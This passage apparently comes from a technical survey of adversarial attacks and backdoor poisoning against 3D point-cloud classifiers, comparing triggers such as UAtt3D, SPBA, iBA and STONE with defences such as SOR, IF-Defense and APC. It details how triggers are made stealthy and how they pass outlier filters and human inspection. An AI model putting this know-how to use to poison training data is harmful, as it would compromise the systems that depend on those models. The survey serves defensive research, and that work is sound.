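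These rates are much higher than CoSA's, but it is less clear that every result is a valid adversarial example. An altered chair should still be a chair, and NoPain deliberately blends unlike shapes. On ModelNet40, it treats a border as singular when the angle between the two feature vectors exceeds 1.6. The paper's formula for the angle gives its cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so the threshold is presumably in radians, which would put the vectors more than 90 degrees apart. The Chamfer distance on PointNet was 0.0022, about 30 times SCP's if the two papers scale shapes the same way.

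The autoencoder's ordinary errors may also cause some of the misclassifications, since iBA uses such errors as a trigger. Li and colleagues varied the number of neighbouring shapes and the threshold in their ablations, but did not test shapes decoded without mixing. That control would show how many misclassifications come from the singular borders.

### Filtering, reconstruction and combined training

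Defences either clean the input or retrain the network. The simplest filters delete points. Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes them at random, while statistical outlier removal (SOR) computes each point's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this exceeds

$$\mu+a\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole shape. Ji and colleagues used $k=2$ and $a=1.1$. DUP-Net applies SOR and then a network that fills in more points. IF-Defense reconstructs the surface and moves the points to fit it.

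The alternative is adversarial training, which adds attacked shapes with their correct labels to the training data. Ji and colleagues extended this to hybrid training, which combines attacks that add, delete and move points. In their 2023 benchmark, they computed eleven attacks on a PointNet surrogate and tested them on eight networks. Average accuracy was 67.06% without a defence, 75.19% with SOR, 78.40% with IF-Defense and 79.35% with hybrid training. Combining SOR, hybrid training and the reconstruction network used in IF-Defense gave 83.45%.

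The undefended figure is fairly high because many of the attacks barely transferred. Averaged over all the defences, networks misclassified 12.49% of the shapes altered by an early attack called Perturb, which is close to their ordinary error rate. White-box attacks are a much harder test, so the 83.45% can't be compared with the more recent results below.

### APC: learning to reverse the attack

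Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, trained a small network to undo attacks. For each point, APC combines features of its neighbourhood with features of the whole shape and computes a correction. If $X'$ is the attacked version of a clean shape $X$ and $C$ is the table of corrections, the purified shape is $\tilde X=X'+C$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=L\big(f(\tilde X),y\big)+\frac{a}{|\tilde X|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde X}\min_{p\in X}\|\tilde p-p\|^2+\frac{b}{d}\,\big\|\phi(\tilde X)-\phi(X)\big\|^2$$

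The first term rewards a correct classification. The second brings each point close to the clean shape, and the third brings the $d$ features $\phi$ that the classifier computes from the whole shape close to those of the clean shape. $a$ and $b$ weight the terms, and the classifier's parameters stay fixed.

Jung and colleagues trained APC on clean shapes and three attacks (KNN, HiT-ADV and point deletion), then tested it on those attacks and eight others. They always applied SOR first. The table gives average accuracy over the eleven white-box attacks on ModelNet40.

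| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 41.4% | 14.6% |
| SRS | 55.7% | 65.2% | 54.3% |
| SOR | 65.8% | 75.1% | 69.6% |
| DUP-Net | 72.3% | 77.4% | 42.2% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| Hybrid training | 80.1% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| APC | 84.7% | 84.9% | 83.4% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. With SOR, PointNet correctly classified 84.6% of the shapes altered by IFGM but only 16.7% of those altered by HiT-ADV. HiT-ADV deforms shapes smoothly, which leaves few outliers for SOR to delete. Accuracy against HiT-ADV was 83.6% with IF-Defense and 85.9% with APC.

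APC's advantage comes partly from training on three of the test attacks. On PointNet, it leads IF-Defense by 4.1 percentage points over all eleven attacks, but by 2.3 over the eight it was not trained on. The largest gap is for point deletion, where APC reached 79.4% and IF-Defense 58.3%.

APC also processes a shape in 0.002 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense. It reduces accuracy on clean shapes by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points. On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scans, APC's average accuracy was 76.1% to 82.9%, compared with 42.2% to 50.6% for IF-Defense, whose accuracy on clean scans was almost as low. IF-Defense's reconstruction network may handle the missing parts and noise in real data poorly.

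A defender can train APC with one classifier and use it to protect another. APC trained with PointNet works well for PointNet++ (83.1%) and DGCNN (81.5%). But when trained with either of those two, it protects PointNet only 77.2% of the time, less than IF-Defense's 80.6%. Jung and colleagues describe APC as consistently better than the alternatives in these tests, which is not true when PointNet is the classifier being protected.

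A more serious limitation is that the attacks in the main experiments target only the classifier. APC is differentiable, so an attacker who knew about it could compute gradients through APC and the classifier together. "White-box" here therefore means that the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence.

### PWAVEP: removing the fine components

APC requires examples of attacks. *PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a purification method that needs the classifier's gradients but no training or clean data. The method uses the same graph frequencies as the spectral triggers.

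Li and colleagues argue that hard-to-see perturbations tend to have high frequencies. Their argument uses the earth mover's distance ($EMD$), a form of Wasserstein distance. For a perturbation of one coordinate, they derive the bound

$$EMD\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{|E|}}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{\hat\Delta_k^2}{\lambda_k}}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of links in the graph, $N$ is the number of points, and $\hat\Delta_k$ is the strength of the perturbation at eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. If the attacker moves a component from eigenvalue 1 to eigenvalue 4 without changing its strength, its contribution to the bound halves. An attacker who wants a small distance therefore has a reason to use high frequencies.

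PWAVEP splits the shape into frequency components using graph wavelets, which show where on the surface each frequency occurs and how strongly. It gives each point a risk score based on the classifier's gradient and the sparsity of the surrounding points. It then deletes the points with the highest scores and weakens the high-frequency components at points with moderate scores. According to Li and colleagues, this raises accuracy on attacked shapes from near 0% to up to 97%, while lowering accuracy on clean shapes by about one percentage point.

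The bound explains an incentive that attackers can ignore. The AOF attack changes low frequencies because such changes transfer better, and HiT-ADV's smooth bends also depend less on fine detail. A filter that weakens high frequencies therefore removes less of these changes.

### UAtt3D: an evenly sampled shape

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* introduced UAtt3D for attackers who do not know in advance what access they will have. They use it as a backdoor trigger if they can poison the training data, or as a test-time attack if they can only submit inputs to a finished model.

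The usual way to hide an attack is to keep every point as close as possible to its original position, but this limits the attack's strength and still leaves some visible damage. UAtt3D moves most of the points but spreads them evenly over the surface, so the altered cloud can look tidier than the original.

A random sample of points on a surface has clumps and gaps. If a patch contains 10 of the 1,024 points on average, a random sample will typically put between 7 and 13 there, because the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. An even sample puts close to 10 points in every such patch. The difference barely affects the outline of the object, but a network that compares neighbouring points can detect it.

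The resampling first approximates the surface from the existing points, then uses rays to choose new positions for most of those points. Two angles, $\eta$ and $\gamma$, set each ray's direction, and the experiments start from $\eta=\pi/2$ and $\gamma=\pi$. Further optimisation adjusts the resampled cloud for one of two purposes.

In test-time mode, the victim model's weights are fixed, and the attacker adjusts the point cloud to move its features away from those of its own class. The experiments use 16 starting points and a balancing parameter of 0.5, which presumably weighs misclassification against the quality of the resampled shape. This is the general test-time problem with a different starting point and a different standard for visual quality.

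In backdoor mode, the attacker optimises the resampling on a DGCNN surrogate, beginning with the angles above, to give the resampled shapes a feature that a network can learn. The attacker then resamples 5% of the training shapes and changes their labels to the target class. The victim minimises the ordinary poisoning objective, with the resampling in place of $G$.

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports a backdoor success rate of 92.06% against DGCNN on ModelNet40. On ScanObjectNN, which has less clean data, the success rate was 91.26% as a backdoor and 99.40% as a test-time attack. On four damaged versions of ModelNet40, it was 97.66% to 99.83% as a backdoor and 91.08% to 96.96% at test time. DGCNN was the victim in all these tests, so the backdoor's surrogate and victim had the same architecture.

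The even spacing seems to matter more for appearance than for success. In the ablation, two older resampling methods, adjusted to give similar success rates, preserved the shape less well. Choosing the initial angles at random usually made little difference to success.

UAtt3D would be hard to use on a physical object because its signal lies in the arrangement of the sampled points. An attacker would probably have to alter the digital file after the scan.

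### Swapping triggers and test-time attacks

To justify a combined method, the same paper tested whether existing attacks could already serve both purposes. It applied four backdoor triggers to models without a backdoor and used two test-time attacks as triggers for poisoning.

| Method | Original purpose | Success when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I (sphere) | Backdoor | 23.66% |
| PointBA-O (rotation) | Backdoor | 19.33% |
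| IRBA (uneven stretching) | Backdoor | 9.66% |
| IBAPC (spectral trigger) | Backdoor | 9.20% |
| HiT-ADV (smooth bending) | Test-time | 58.10% |
| IFGM (gradient steps) | Test-time | 59.54% |

The paper concludes that neither kind of attack works for the other purpose, which reasonably describes the first four results. If any wrong label counts as a success, the rates for IRBA and IBAPC are close to a clean network's ordinary error rate. The sphere and the rotation add perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points to that rate. Neither increase needs a backdoor to explain it, because the sphere replaces real points and introduces a foreign object, and a network trained on upright shapes may be sensitive to rotation.

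The results for HiT-ADV and IFGM are harder to dismiss. Their success rates of near 60% are poor for a backdoor but far above chance if only the target label counts as a success. An untargeted attack on ModelNet40 could produce any of 39 wrong labels, so it would seldom produce the target label by chance. In that case, the victim model must have learned to recognise a feature that the altered shapes share, such as the stray points left by IFGM.

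If any wrong label counts as a success, however, the attacks may be fooling the poisoned model the same way they fool a clean one. The description of the experiment does not settle this or name the victim network. Running the same two attacks on an unpoisoned copy of the victim, and counting target labels separately from other wrong labels, would distinguish the two explanations.

The difference between the two tasks helps to explain why the swaps fail as often as they do. Let $m(X)$ be the clean network's score for the correct label minus its score for the strongest rival. A small change $\Delta$ alters this margin by approximately

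$$m(X+\Delta)-m(X)\approx\langle\nabla m(X),\Delta\rangle$$

A test-time attack has to reduce the clean network's margin $m(X)$ to zero or below. The gradient of the margin differs from shape to shape, so the best change does too. A backdoor trigger has to leave a mark that the victim network can recognise across many shapes. It does not have to reduce the clean network's margin, because poisoning changes the network. IFGM strongly affects a clean model, but its objective does not require its changes to be consistent across shapes.

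AdvDoor and MorphNet are designed to meet both requirements with one change, but the results for IBAPC and IRBA indicate that a trigger can work without an adversarial effect.

The attacker optimises UAtt3D's change separately for each mode, so the method is not evidence that one change meets both requirements. The swap experiment leaves out UAtt3D. Applying its backdoor version to a clean model would be a direct test. A success rate near the ordinary error rate would mean that the two modes use the same method of moving points but fool the network in different ways.

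## How learned and fixed triggers compare

Testing whether optimisation makes a backdoor stronger, harder to see or both requires using fixed and learned triggers against the same networks, with the same share of poisoned data. Three papers have done this for point clouds, those that introduced SPBA, iBA and UAtt3D. In each paper, the team's own attack came out best overall, and the team also chose the settings for the rival attacks.

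### SPBA against four other attacks

Feng and colleagues tested three fixed triggers and two learned ones on ModelNet40, poisoning 10% of the training shapes for each. Each cell below gives the success rate, the benign accuracy and the Chamfer distance, which is multiplied by 1,000 here and in the rest of this section.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | PointBA-I (sphere) | PointBA-O (rotation) | IRBA | IBAPC (learned) | SPBA (learned) |
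|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.1 | 99.0 / 89.7 / 4.08 | 94.8 / 88.2 / 5.31 | 93.3 / 88.3 / 18.54 | 91.6 / 88.2 / 3.04 | 97.9 / 88.9 / 2.60 |
| PointNet++ | 90.8 | 98.9 / 90.4 / 4.08 | 96.7 / 89.6 / 5.31 | 98.3 / 90.4 / 18.54 | 95.6 / 89.7 / 0.68 | 98.0 / 89.4 / 0.11 |
| DGCNN | 89.8 | 100 / 91.1 / 4.08 | 95.0 / 89.7 / 5.31 | 92.4 / 89.6 / 18.54 | 95.4 / 88.2 / 0.87 | 97.6 / 89.8 / 0.69 |
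| PointNeXt | 89.2 | 95.8 / 88.2 / 4.08 | 96.3 / 88.9 / 5.31 | 92.5 / 88.4 / 18.54 | 96.6 / 88.7 / 1.48 | 96.9 / 88.6 / 0.92 |
| Average | 89.7 | 98.4 / 89.8 / 4.08 | 95.7 / 89.1 / 5.31 | 94.1 / 89.2 / 18.54 | 94.8 / 88.7 / 1.52 | 97.6 / 89.2 / 1.08 |

The fixed sphere has the highest average success rate and beats the learned trigger SPBA on three of the four networks. IBAPC, the other learned trigger, does slightly worse on average than a plain 10-degree rotation. SPBA beats the rotation by 1.9 percentage points and beats IRBA by 3.5. On this evidence, optimisation does not reliably make an attack stronger.

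Learning the trigger does not protect benign accuracy either. On average, IBAPC lowers it by 1.0 point and SPBA by 0.6, about as much as the rotation and IRBA do, while the sphere does not lower it. These differences are too small to rank the attacks. The DGCNN backdoored with the sphere scored 1.3 points higher than the clean one, which is more likely due to chance variation between training runs than to any benefit of poisoning.

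The learned triggers have a clear advantage in Chamfer distance. SPBA's average is about a quarter of the sphere trigger's and a fifth of the rotation trigger's. The advantage depends on the victim model, as SPBA's distance is 37 times smaller than the sphere's on PointNet++ but only 36% smaller on PointNet.

The results on ShapeNetPart are similar. On average, the sphere succeeds 99.7% of the time with a Chamfer distance of 7.48, SPBA 98.6% with a distance of 0.51, and IBAPC 96.5% with a distance of 0.80.

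This comparison mixes two kinds of attacker. SPBA and IBAPC need control of the victim's training, while the sphere, the rotation and IRBA need only poisoned data. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training throughout, but they run the fixed triggers at preset strengths without using that control to tune them. Such an attacker could at least reduce the rotation angle until the success rate began to fall.

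Reducing the rotation from 10 degrees to 5 might close much of the gap, since about 5 degrees was enough for a high success rate in Li and colleagues' tests. Halving the angle halves how far each point moves, which cuts a squared distance by up to a factor of four. The rotation's Chamfer distance could then be as low as 1.3, close to SPBA's average of 1.08. Feng and colleagues' table therefore compares a tuned trigger with an untuned rotation, because they tested only 10 degrees.

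### iBA against fixed triggers with the same access

Bian and colleagues compared four attacks that all rely only on poisoned data, which makes theirs the fairer test. They poisoned 2% of the training shapes. The table gives success rates on ModelNet40 for five networks, then the average benign accuracy and two distances. The clean networks averaged 90.7% accuracy.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PCT | PointCNN | Benign accuracy | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
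|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.7% | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| PointBA-O | 78.2% | 91.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| IRBA | 81.3% | 95.4% | 81.9% | 74.2% | 77.0% | 90.2% | 4.7 | 0.14 |
| iBA (learned) | 82.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 90.7% | 2.0 | 0.13 |

The sphere's success rate was at least 99.8% on every network, including on ModelNet10 and ShapeNetPart. A learned trigger can hardly improve on that, so any advantage over the sphere has to come from being less visible. iBA's Chamfer distance is about half the sphere's, but its success rate on PointNet is nearly 18 points lower.

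iBA usually succeeds much more often than the remaining two fixed triggers. Its average success rate is 96.0%, against 83.2% for the rotation and 82.0% for IRBA. Varying the trigger from shape to shape cannot fully explain iBA's results, because IRBA also deforms each shape differently but has a lower success rate and more than twice the Chamfer distance. PointNet is again the exception, with iBA and IRBA less than a percentage point apart on ModelNet40 and IRBA ahead on ModelNet10 by 83.1% to 81.3%.

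The rotation is less visible than iBA by both distances in the table, so part of iBA's higher success rate may come from making a larger change. On ShapeNetPart, where the Chamfer distances are almost equal (1.3 for iBA and 1.4 for the rotation), iBA still succeeded 98.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.8% for the rotation. However, iBA's Hausdorff distance there was nearly twice as large, so the two changes were not fully matched in size.

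Much of iBA's advantage seems to come from needing fewer poisoned examples. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, with 10% of the data poisoned, the rotation and IRBA succeeded more than 92% of the time on every network. Bian and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for DGCNN on ModelNet10. At 1%, iBA's success rate was still high, but the rates for the rotation and IRBA had fallen considerably.

It would be wrong to credit all of this to optimisation, because iBA's autoencoder trains only to copy shapes accurately.

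### UAtt3D and the problem of comparing distances

UAtt3D's attacker also needs only poisoned data, plus a surrogate network. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* compares UAtt3D's visibility with that of four other backdoor attacks on ModelNet40.

| Attack | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| IRBA | 20.9 | 0.087 |
| NRBdoor | 8.5 | 0.045 |
| PointBA-I | 4.9 | 0.112 |
| PCBA (learned position) | 4.6 | 0.106 |
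| UAtt3D (learned) | 4.0 | 0.024 |

UAtt3D's Chamfer distance is only 18% lower than the sphere's, but its Hausdorff distance is 78% lower because it leaves no separate cluster of points. PCBA's optimised position reduces both distances by only about 5% compared with the fixed sphere.

With 5% of the data poisoned, UAtt3D succeeded 92.1% of the time on DGCNN, compared with 89.8% for the rotation. The margin is small, and the abstract of *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* describes the attack's stealthiness as outstanding but its efficiency as only competitive.

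IBAPC is missing from this distance table, although the same paper uses it as a baseline elsewhere, and it would probably have come first. Distances from different papers are not directly comparable, but IRBA appears in all three comparisons, so the next table gives each attack's Chamfer distance on ModelNet40 as a percentage of IRBA's in the same paper.

| Attack | SPBA paper | iBA paper | UAtt3D paper |
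|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I | 22% | 87% | 23% |
| PointBA-O | 29% | 28% | – |
| NRBdoor | – | – | 41% |
| PCBA | – | – | 22% |
| iBA | – | 43% | – |
| UAtt3D | – | – | 19% |
| IBAPC | 8% | – | – |
| SPBA | 6% | – | – |

The rotation's share is almost the same in the two papers that measured it, which gives some confidence in this yardstick. The absolute distances for both the rotation and IRBA are about four times as large in Feng and colleagues' paper as in Bian and colleagues', on ModelNet40 and on ShapeNetPart. This constant factor suggests that the teams scaled the shapes or defined the distance differently, rather than running different attacks.

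By this measure, the two triggers trained jointly with the victim are the least visible, at 6% and 8%. The attacks that only poison data range from 19% to 87%, and iBA is more visible than the fixed rotation. Access to the victim's training is therefore associated with a larger reduction in visibility than learning the trigger alone. But the jointly trained triggers are also the two spectral ones, so the way they move points may also make them less visible.

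The sphere's share varies from 22% to 87% because its Chamfer distance depends on settings the experimenter chooses. A sphere with a fraction $s$ of the points, at distance $d$ from the object, adds roughly $sd^2$ to the Chamfer distance. Bian and colleagues used 2% of the points and placed the sphere in a far corner. With their Hausdorff distance of 0.47, the formula gives $0.02\times0.47^2\approx0.0044$, close to the 0.0041 they measured. Feng and colleagues used 3% of the points and a different position. Using fewer points or moving the sphere closer would make it look better in any of these tables.

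Below a certain level, a smaller Chamfer distance also means little. If points fall at random on a surface of area $a$, the squared distance from any location to the nearest of $n$ points is $a/(\pi n)$ on average. For 1,024 points and an area of 2, this is about 0.0006, so two independent samples of the same untouched chair would have a Chamfer distance of about 1.2 thousandths, counting both directions. The exact value depends on the scale of the shapes. SPBA's average of 1.08 thousandths is about the same size, so its change may be no larger than the difference between two scans. The two kinds of change can still look different, because new samples stay on the surface, while SPBA can move points off it.

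The same calculation is relevant to UAtt3D, which deliberately redistributes points over the surface. Part of its distance of 4.0 must come from this redistribution, which can happen without changing the object's outline. None of the three comparisons includes a clean shape sampled a second time, which would be a useful baseline for all these attacks.

### What people notice

Human ratings avoid some of these problems, but they depend heavily on what else the participants see. Feng and colleagues showed 20 computer scientists ten objects. For each object, participants saw a clean reference and five triggered versions in random order, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each version was to have been modified. The average ratings were 4.79 for the sphere, 4.05 for IRBA, 3.33 for the rotation, 2.76 for IBAPC and 1.53 for SPBA.

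Both learned triggers looked less suspicious than all three fixed ones. The sphere received the worst rating even though it had the smallest Chamfer distance of the fixed triggers. People evidently notice a small foreign object more easily than a slight change spread over the whole shape.

IRBA's score of 4.05 in the test by Feng and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the 1.4 to 2.4 it received in the test by Gao and colleagues, who invented it. Both tests used the same protocol and scale, with 20 participants each. However, participants in the later test could compare IRBA directly with much fainter triggers, which may have made it look more suspicious. IRBA and SPBA were each rated the least suspicious attack in their own inventors' test. The ranking within a test is more informative than the scores, but it would be more convincing if an independent team obtained it.

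In the survey for *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, participants instead saw pictures of four point clouds of the same kind of object and chose the one they thought was the best and of the highest quality. The ten questions received 1,760 answers, which implies 176 participants. Each question included one cloud altered by UAtt3D, and the other three came from clean data or from six other attacks.

People chose the UAtt3D cloud in 1,419 of the 1,760 answers, or 80.6%. Clean clouds appeared in half the questions, and people chose them in 170 of 880 answers, or 19.3%. Random guessing would give 25%. The figures for the rival backdoor attacks were 7.4% for IBAPC, 5.4% for the sphere and 4.3% for IRBA.

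The result is good evidence that people find evenly spaced points attractive, but not that they cannot detect the trigger. Participants strongly preferred the altered UAtt3D clouds to the clean ones shown with them, so they must have seen a difference. If the two had been indistinguishable, they would have received about the same number of votes. In LIRA's inspection test, by contrast, participants knew about the attack and accepted triggered and clean images as genuine at almost the same rate.

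An untrained person checking a dataset for damaged shapes, as in the test, would probably let UAtt3D's clouds through. Someone who knew about the attack could look for clouds that are too regular, either by eye or with a program. On ModelNet40 shapes with one kind of damage, the paper's measure of how much point density fluctuates averaged 2.92 for the clean clouds and 0.33 for the altered ones. These averages do not show how many individual clouds a threshold would separate.

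The test is also a weak basis for ranking the other attacks. Half of the competing clouds came from test-time attacks, which do not use a backdoor. The sphere and IRBA appeared in only two of the ten questions each, and the rotation, iBA and SPBA did not appear. Because every question contained a UAtt3D cloud, each other attack's share mainly reflects how often people preferred it to UAtt3D.

### STONE: one sphere for several targets

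A fixed trigger can also be more convenient. In most of these attacks, the attacker chooses one target label before poisoning the data. *STONE* instead uses the position of a sphere to select one of several labels. The model might label any object a table if the sphere is in one corner and a lamp if it is in the opposite corner.

*STONE* argues for the sphere using four requirements. A trigger should have explicit parameters, work on objects of any class, stay equally inconspicuous when its parameters change, and survive common data augmentation. According to the paper, only the sphere meets all four. The rotation trigger does not survive augmentation, IRBA becomes too visible when its parameters change, and iBA has no explicit parameters because a trained network generates its trigger. The requirements do not include surviving outlier filters, which are the sphere's main weakness.

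To avoid confusion between targets, the spheres have to be far enough apart. *STONE* models the probability of the target label when the sphere is a distance $d$ from its position in training as

$$p(d)=\frac{A+B_0\,e^{-\kappa d^2}}{C+B_0\,e^{-\kappa d^2}}$$

$A$ is the input's total similarity to clean training shapes of the target class, and $C$ is its total similarity to all clean shapes. $B_0$ is its similarity to the poisoned shapes when the sphere is in the right place, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. At large distances, $p$ approaches $A/C$, which is about 1 divided by the number of classes. The derivation replaces the network with a similarity function that already decays with distance, so the formula describes the expected behaviour but does not prove it.

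The experiment is more persuasive. With 2% of ModelNet10 poisoned, a PointNet trained on a sphere at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) gave the target label almost every time. When the sphere moved along the diagonal of the cube, the success rate generally fell with distance, reaching 5% at a reported distance of 0.26. The paper gives the sphere's position there as (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), but that is $0.2\sqrt3\approx0.35$ away. The sphere also moved towards the middle of the object, where other points may partly hide it, so distance may not be the only cause of the fall.

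The attack spaces its spheres widely by starting with one corner and repeatedly adding the candidate position farthest from those already chosen. For four targets, this puts the spheres at least 1.0 apart in a cube of side 1. Each sphere has a radius of 0.05 and contains 1% of the points. A second version gives each target a pair of spheres.

With 1% of ModelNet40 poisoned in total, or about 25 shapes per target, single spheres had an average success rate of 94.4% on PointNet, 95.6% on PointNet++ and 97.5% on DGCNN. Pairs of spheres reached at least 99.4%, but they replaced twice as many points. When the attacker instead poisoned 1% of the data for each target, the success rate of single spheres on PointNet fell only from 100% with one target to 99.4% with four. Benign accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the clean model's 87.9%.

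*STONE* assumes an attacker who can only poison data, but its experiments keep the version of the victim model with the highest sum of benign accuracy and attack success rate. This favours the attacker, because a real user would not measure the success rate. The effect is probably small, since choosing by accuracy alone lowered the success rate only from 95.6% to 94.2% in the one example given.

*STONE* argues against learned triggers without testing a multi-target version of iBA. iBA has one adjustable number, its strength $t$, but a network might struggle to distinguish stronger and weaker versions of the same distortion. An attacker could instead train a separate autoencoder for each target, since different training losses produce different errors. MorphNet and the extension of IBAPC already handle several targets, though MorphNet succeeds much less often and IBAPC needs control of the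 victim's training. The sphere is easier to extend because each new target requires only another set of coordinates.

### Why a sphere steers autoencoders better

Classification may hide some differences between triggers, because a triggered chair counts as a complete success if "toilet" gets the highest score. An autoencoder outputs a whole shape, so its error can show how completely the trigger controls the output. Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data to make autoencoders output one chosen shape for every triggered input. They measured the Chamfer distance between the output and that shape, so a lower number means a more effective trigger. The second number in each cell is the result with their added loss term, which removes traces of the original object from the latent code.

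| Victim and dataset | PointBA-I | IRBA | iBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoldingNet, ModelNet10 | 1.5 → 1.3 | 4.4 → 3.4 | 2.2 → 1.9 |
| FoldingNet, ModelNet40 | 1.1 → 0.9 | 5.9 → 5.1 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| FoldingNet, ShapeNetPart | 1.6 → 1.4 | 22.1 → 13.8 | 4.7 → 2.3 |
| PointDiffusion, ModelNet10 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 10.3 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 2.9 |

With ordinary poisoning, the fixed sphere is the most accurate trigger in every row. The team includes inventors of both iBA and IRBA, so it had no obvious reason to favour the sphere. Differences in how well the victim models learned their ordinary task are also unlikely to explain the result, because on ModelNet10 their error on clean shapes was 5.4 with the sphere and 5.8 with each of the other two triggers.

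Which trigger works best depends on the target shape. Yang and colleagues tried six target shapes on ModelNet10. The sphere trigger was best for the monitor, table, desk and bag, but iBA was better for the earphone (3.4 against 3.9) and the aeroplane (1.6 against 2.2), neither of which belongs to a ModelNet10 class. With the extra loss term, the sphere was best for all six.

Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to source geometry, meaning information about the original object that remains in the triggered input. They model the latent code of a triggered shape as

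$$z=z_{target}+a_c+\varepsilon$$

where $z_{target}$ is a code that the decoder would turn into the chosen shape, $a_c$ is an offset that depends on the original object's class $c$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A slightly deformed chair still looks like a chair, so the encoder, which has learned from clean data to place similar shapes close together, gives it a code near those of other chairs. The decoder then pulls the output back towards a chair. A classifier can ignore such an offset as long as the target label still wins.

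How easily the encoder can separate the trigger from the object seems to matter. In Yang and colleagues' plots of the latent codes, shapes with the sphere form a group well away from the clean shapes, whereas shapes deformed by IRBA lie among or near the clean ones. The amount of remaining geometry cannot be the whole explanation, because the sphere leaves most of the original points in place.

The extra loss term provides some evidence for the explanation. It pushes the codes of triggered shapes towards a single Gaussian cloud, which leaves less room for a separate offset for each class. If these offsets cause the errors, the term should help most where the errors are large. On ShapeNetPart, it reduced the error by 38% for IRBA and 51% for iBA, but only about 12% for the sphere.

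The result for IRBA on ModelNet10 fits less well. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the distances between classes among triggered codes followed those among clean codes. In this case, the similarity barely changed, although the error fell from 4.4 to 3.4. They suggest that the loss term may have removed finer details of the original objects without changing the overall arrangement of the classes.

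In another experiment, they gradually strengthened IRBA's deformation, and the output moved from the original shape towards the chosen one. They interpret this as competition between the trigger and the source geometry. But a stronger deformation both removes source geometry and makes the trigger more conspicuous, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Adding spheres of different sizes to an otherwise unchanged object would vary the trigger while keeping almost all of the source geometry.

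## Outlier removal, augmentation, resampling and adversarial training

The fixed sphere trigger is hard to improve on when the network is undefended, but users can often remove it unknowingly by filtering the shapes, rotating them at random or changing their points. Bian and colleagues describe two ways such steps weaken a backdoor. Trigger damage alters the triggered shapes until the network no longer recognises the trigger. Benign guidance makes correctly labelled clean shapes resemble triggered ones, so the network learns to ignore the resemblance.

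### Outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes any point whose average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours exceeds the cloud's mean by more than $a$ standard deviations. A larger $a$ deletes fewer points. *STONE* counts SOR among the most effective defences to apply before training, especially against inserted points.

The table compares PointBA-I's sphere with five other triggers. Each row comes from the paper that introduced the trigger in the last column, and the arrows point from the success rate without the filter to the rate with it.

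| Filter | Victim and dataset | Sphere | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=30$, deletes the 100 most isolated points | PointNet++, ModelNet10 | 100% → 17.2% | IRBA: 98.1% → 97.2% |
| $k=30$, $a=2$ | PointNet, KITTI | 99.9% → 0.03% | SRBA: 98.7% → 99.2% |
| Deletes points with too few neighbours in a fixed radius | DGCNN, ModelNet10 | 100% → 0% | iBA: 99.5% → 98.9% |
| $k=60$, $a=0.5$ | PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 98.9% → 46.5% | SPBA: 98.0% → 97.4% |
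| $k=65$, $a=1$ | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | falls to 50.5% | UAtt3D: little change |

Li and colleagues, who introduced the sphere, had found it much harder to remove. In their tests, SOR barely affected PointBA-I until $k$ reached 20, and even then its success rate fell by only about 8%.

The number of neighbours, $k$, probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a sphere of radius 0.05 contains 31 points and lies 0.4 away from an object with a surface area of 2. At $k=20$, all the neighbours of a sphere point are in the sphere, at an average distance of about 0.05. The average for a point on the object is about 0.07, so the sphere does not stand out as sparse. At $k=65$, a sphere point has only 30 neighbours in the sphere, and the other 35 are on the object. Its average distance rises to about 0.25, compared with 0.13 for a point on the object. SOR therefore works best against a cluster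 when $k$ exceeds the number of points in it. Li and colleagues allowed up to 51 points, whereas Gao and colleagues used about ten.

The iBA row needs some caution because Bian and colleagues probably used different values from the ones they report. They describe deleting every point with fewer than 50 others within a distance of 0.1, in a cube of side 2. With 1,024 points on a surface of area 8, a typical point has only about four neighbours that close, so this rule would delete nearly the whole object.

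The timing of the filter also matters. Feng and colleagues applied it to the inputs of a trained model. Gao and colleagues applied it during training, where it deletes the sphere but leaves the wrong label in place. With 10% of the data poisoned, benign accuracy on PointNet++ fell from 93.2% to 84.4%, probably because the network was learning from unmarked chairs and beds labelled "table". With IRBA, the filter left the trigger intact and accuracy stayed at 92.9%. A sharp fall in accuracy after filtering could be a sign that the data contains wrong labels.

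PCBA shows that optimisation can help a cluster of points pass a filter. Xiang and colleagues tested a version of the filter with $k=2$ that deletes points whose neighbours are unusually near as well as unusually far. Over seven class pairs on ModelNet40, it cut the average success rate of an evenly spaced sphere of fixed radius from 94% to 31%. Clusters whose size the attacker had matched to the spacing of each object still had average success rates of 87% to 94%, but the attacker had designed them with this kind of filter in mind. A filter with $k$ above 32, the number of points in the cluster, would be a harder test because it measures how isolated the cluster is as well as how dense.

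### Why smooth deformations pass the filter

SOR uses only the distances between neighbouring points. Let a deformation move each point $x$ to $x+u(x)$, and suppose that the movements of two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Then

$$(1-L)\,\|x-y\|\ \le\ \|x+u(x)-y-u(y)\|\ \le\ (1+L)\,\|x-y\|$$

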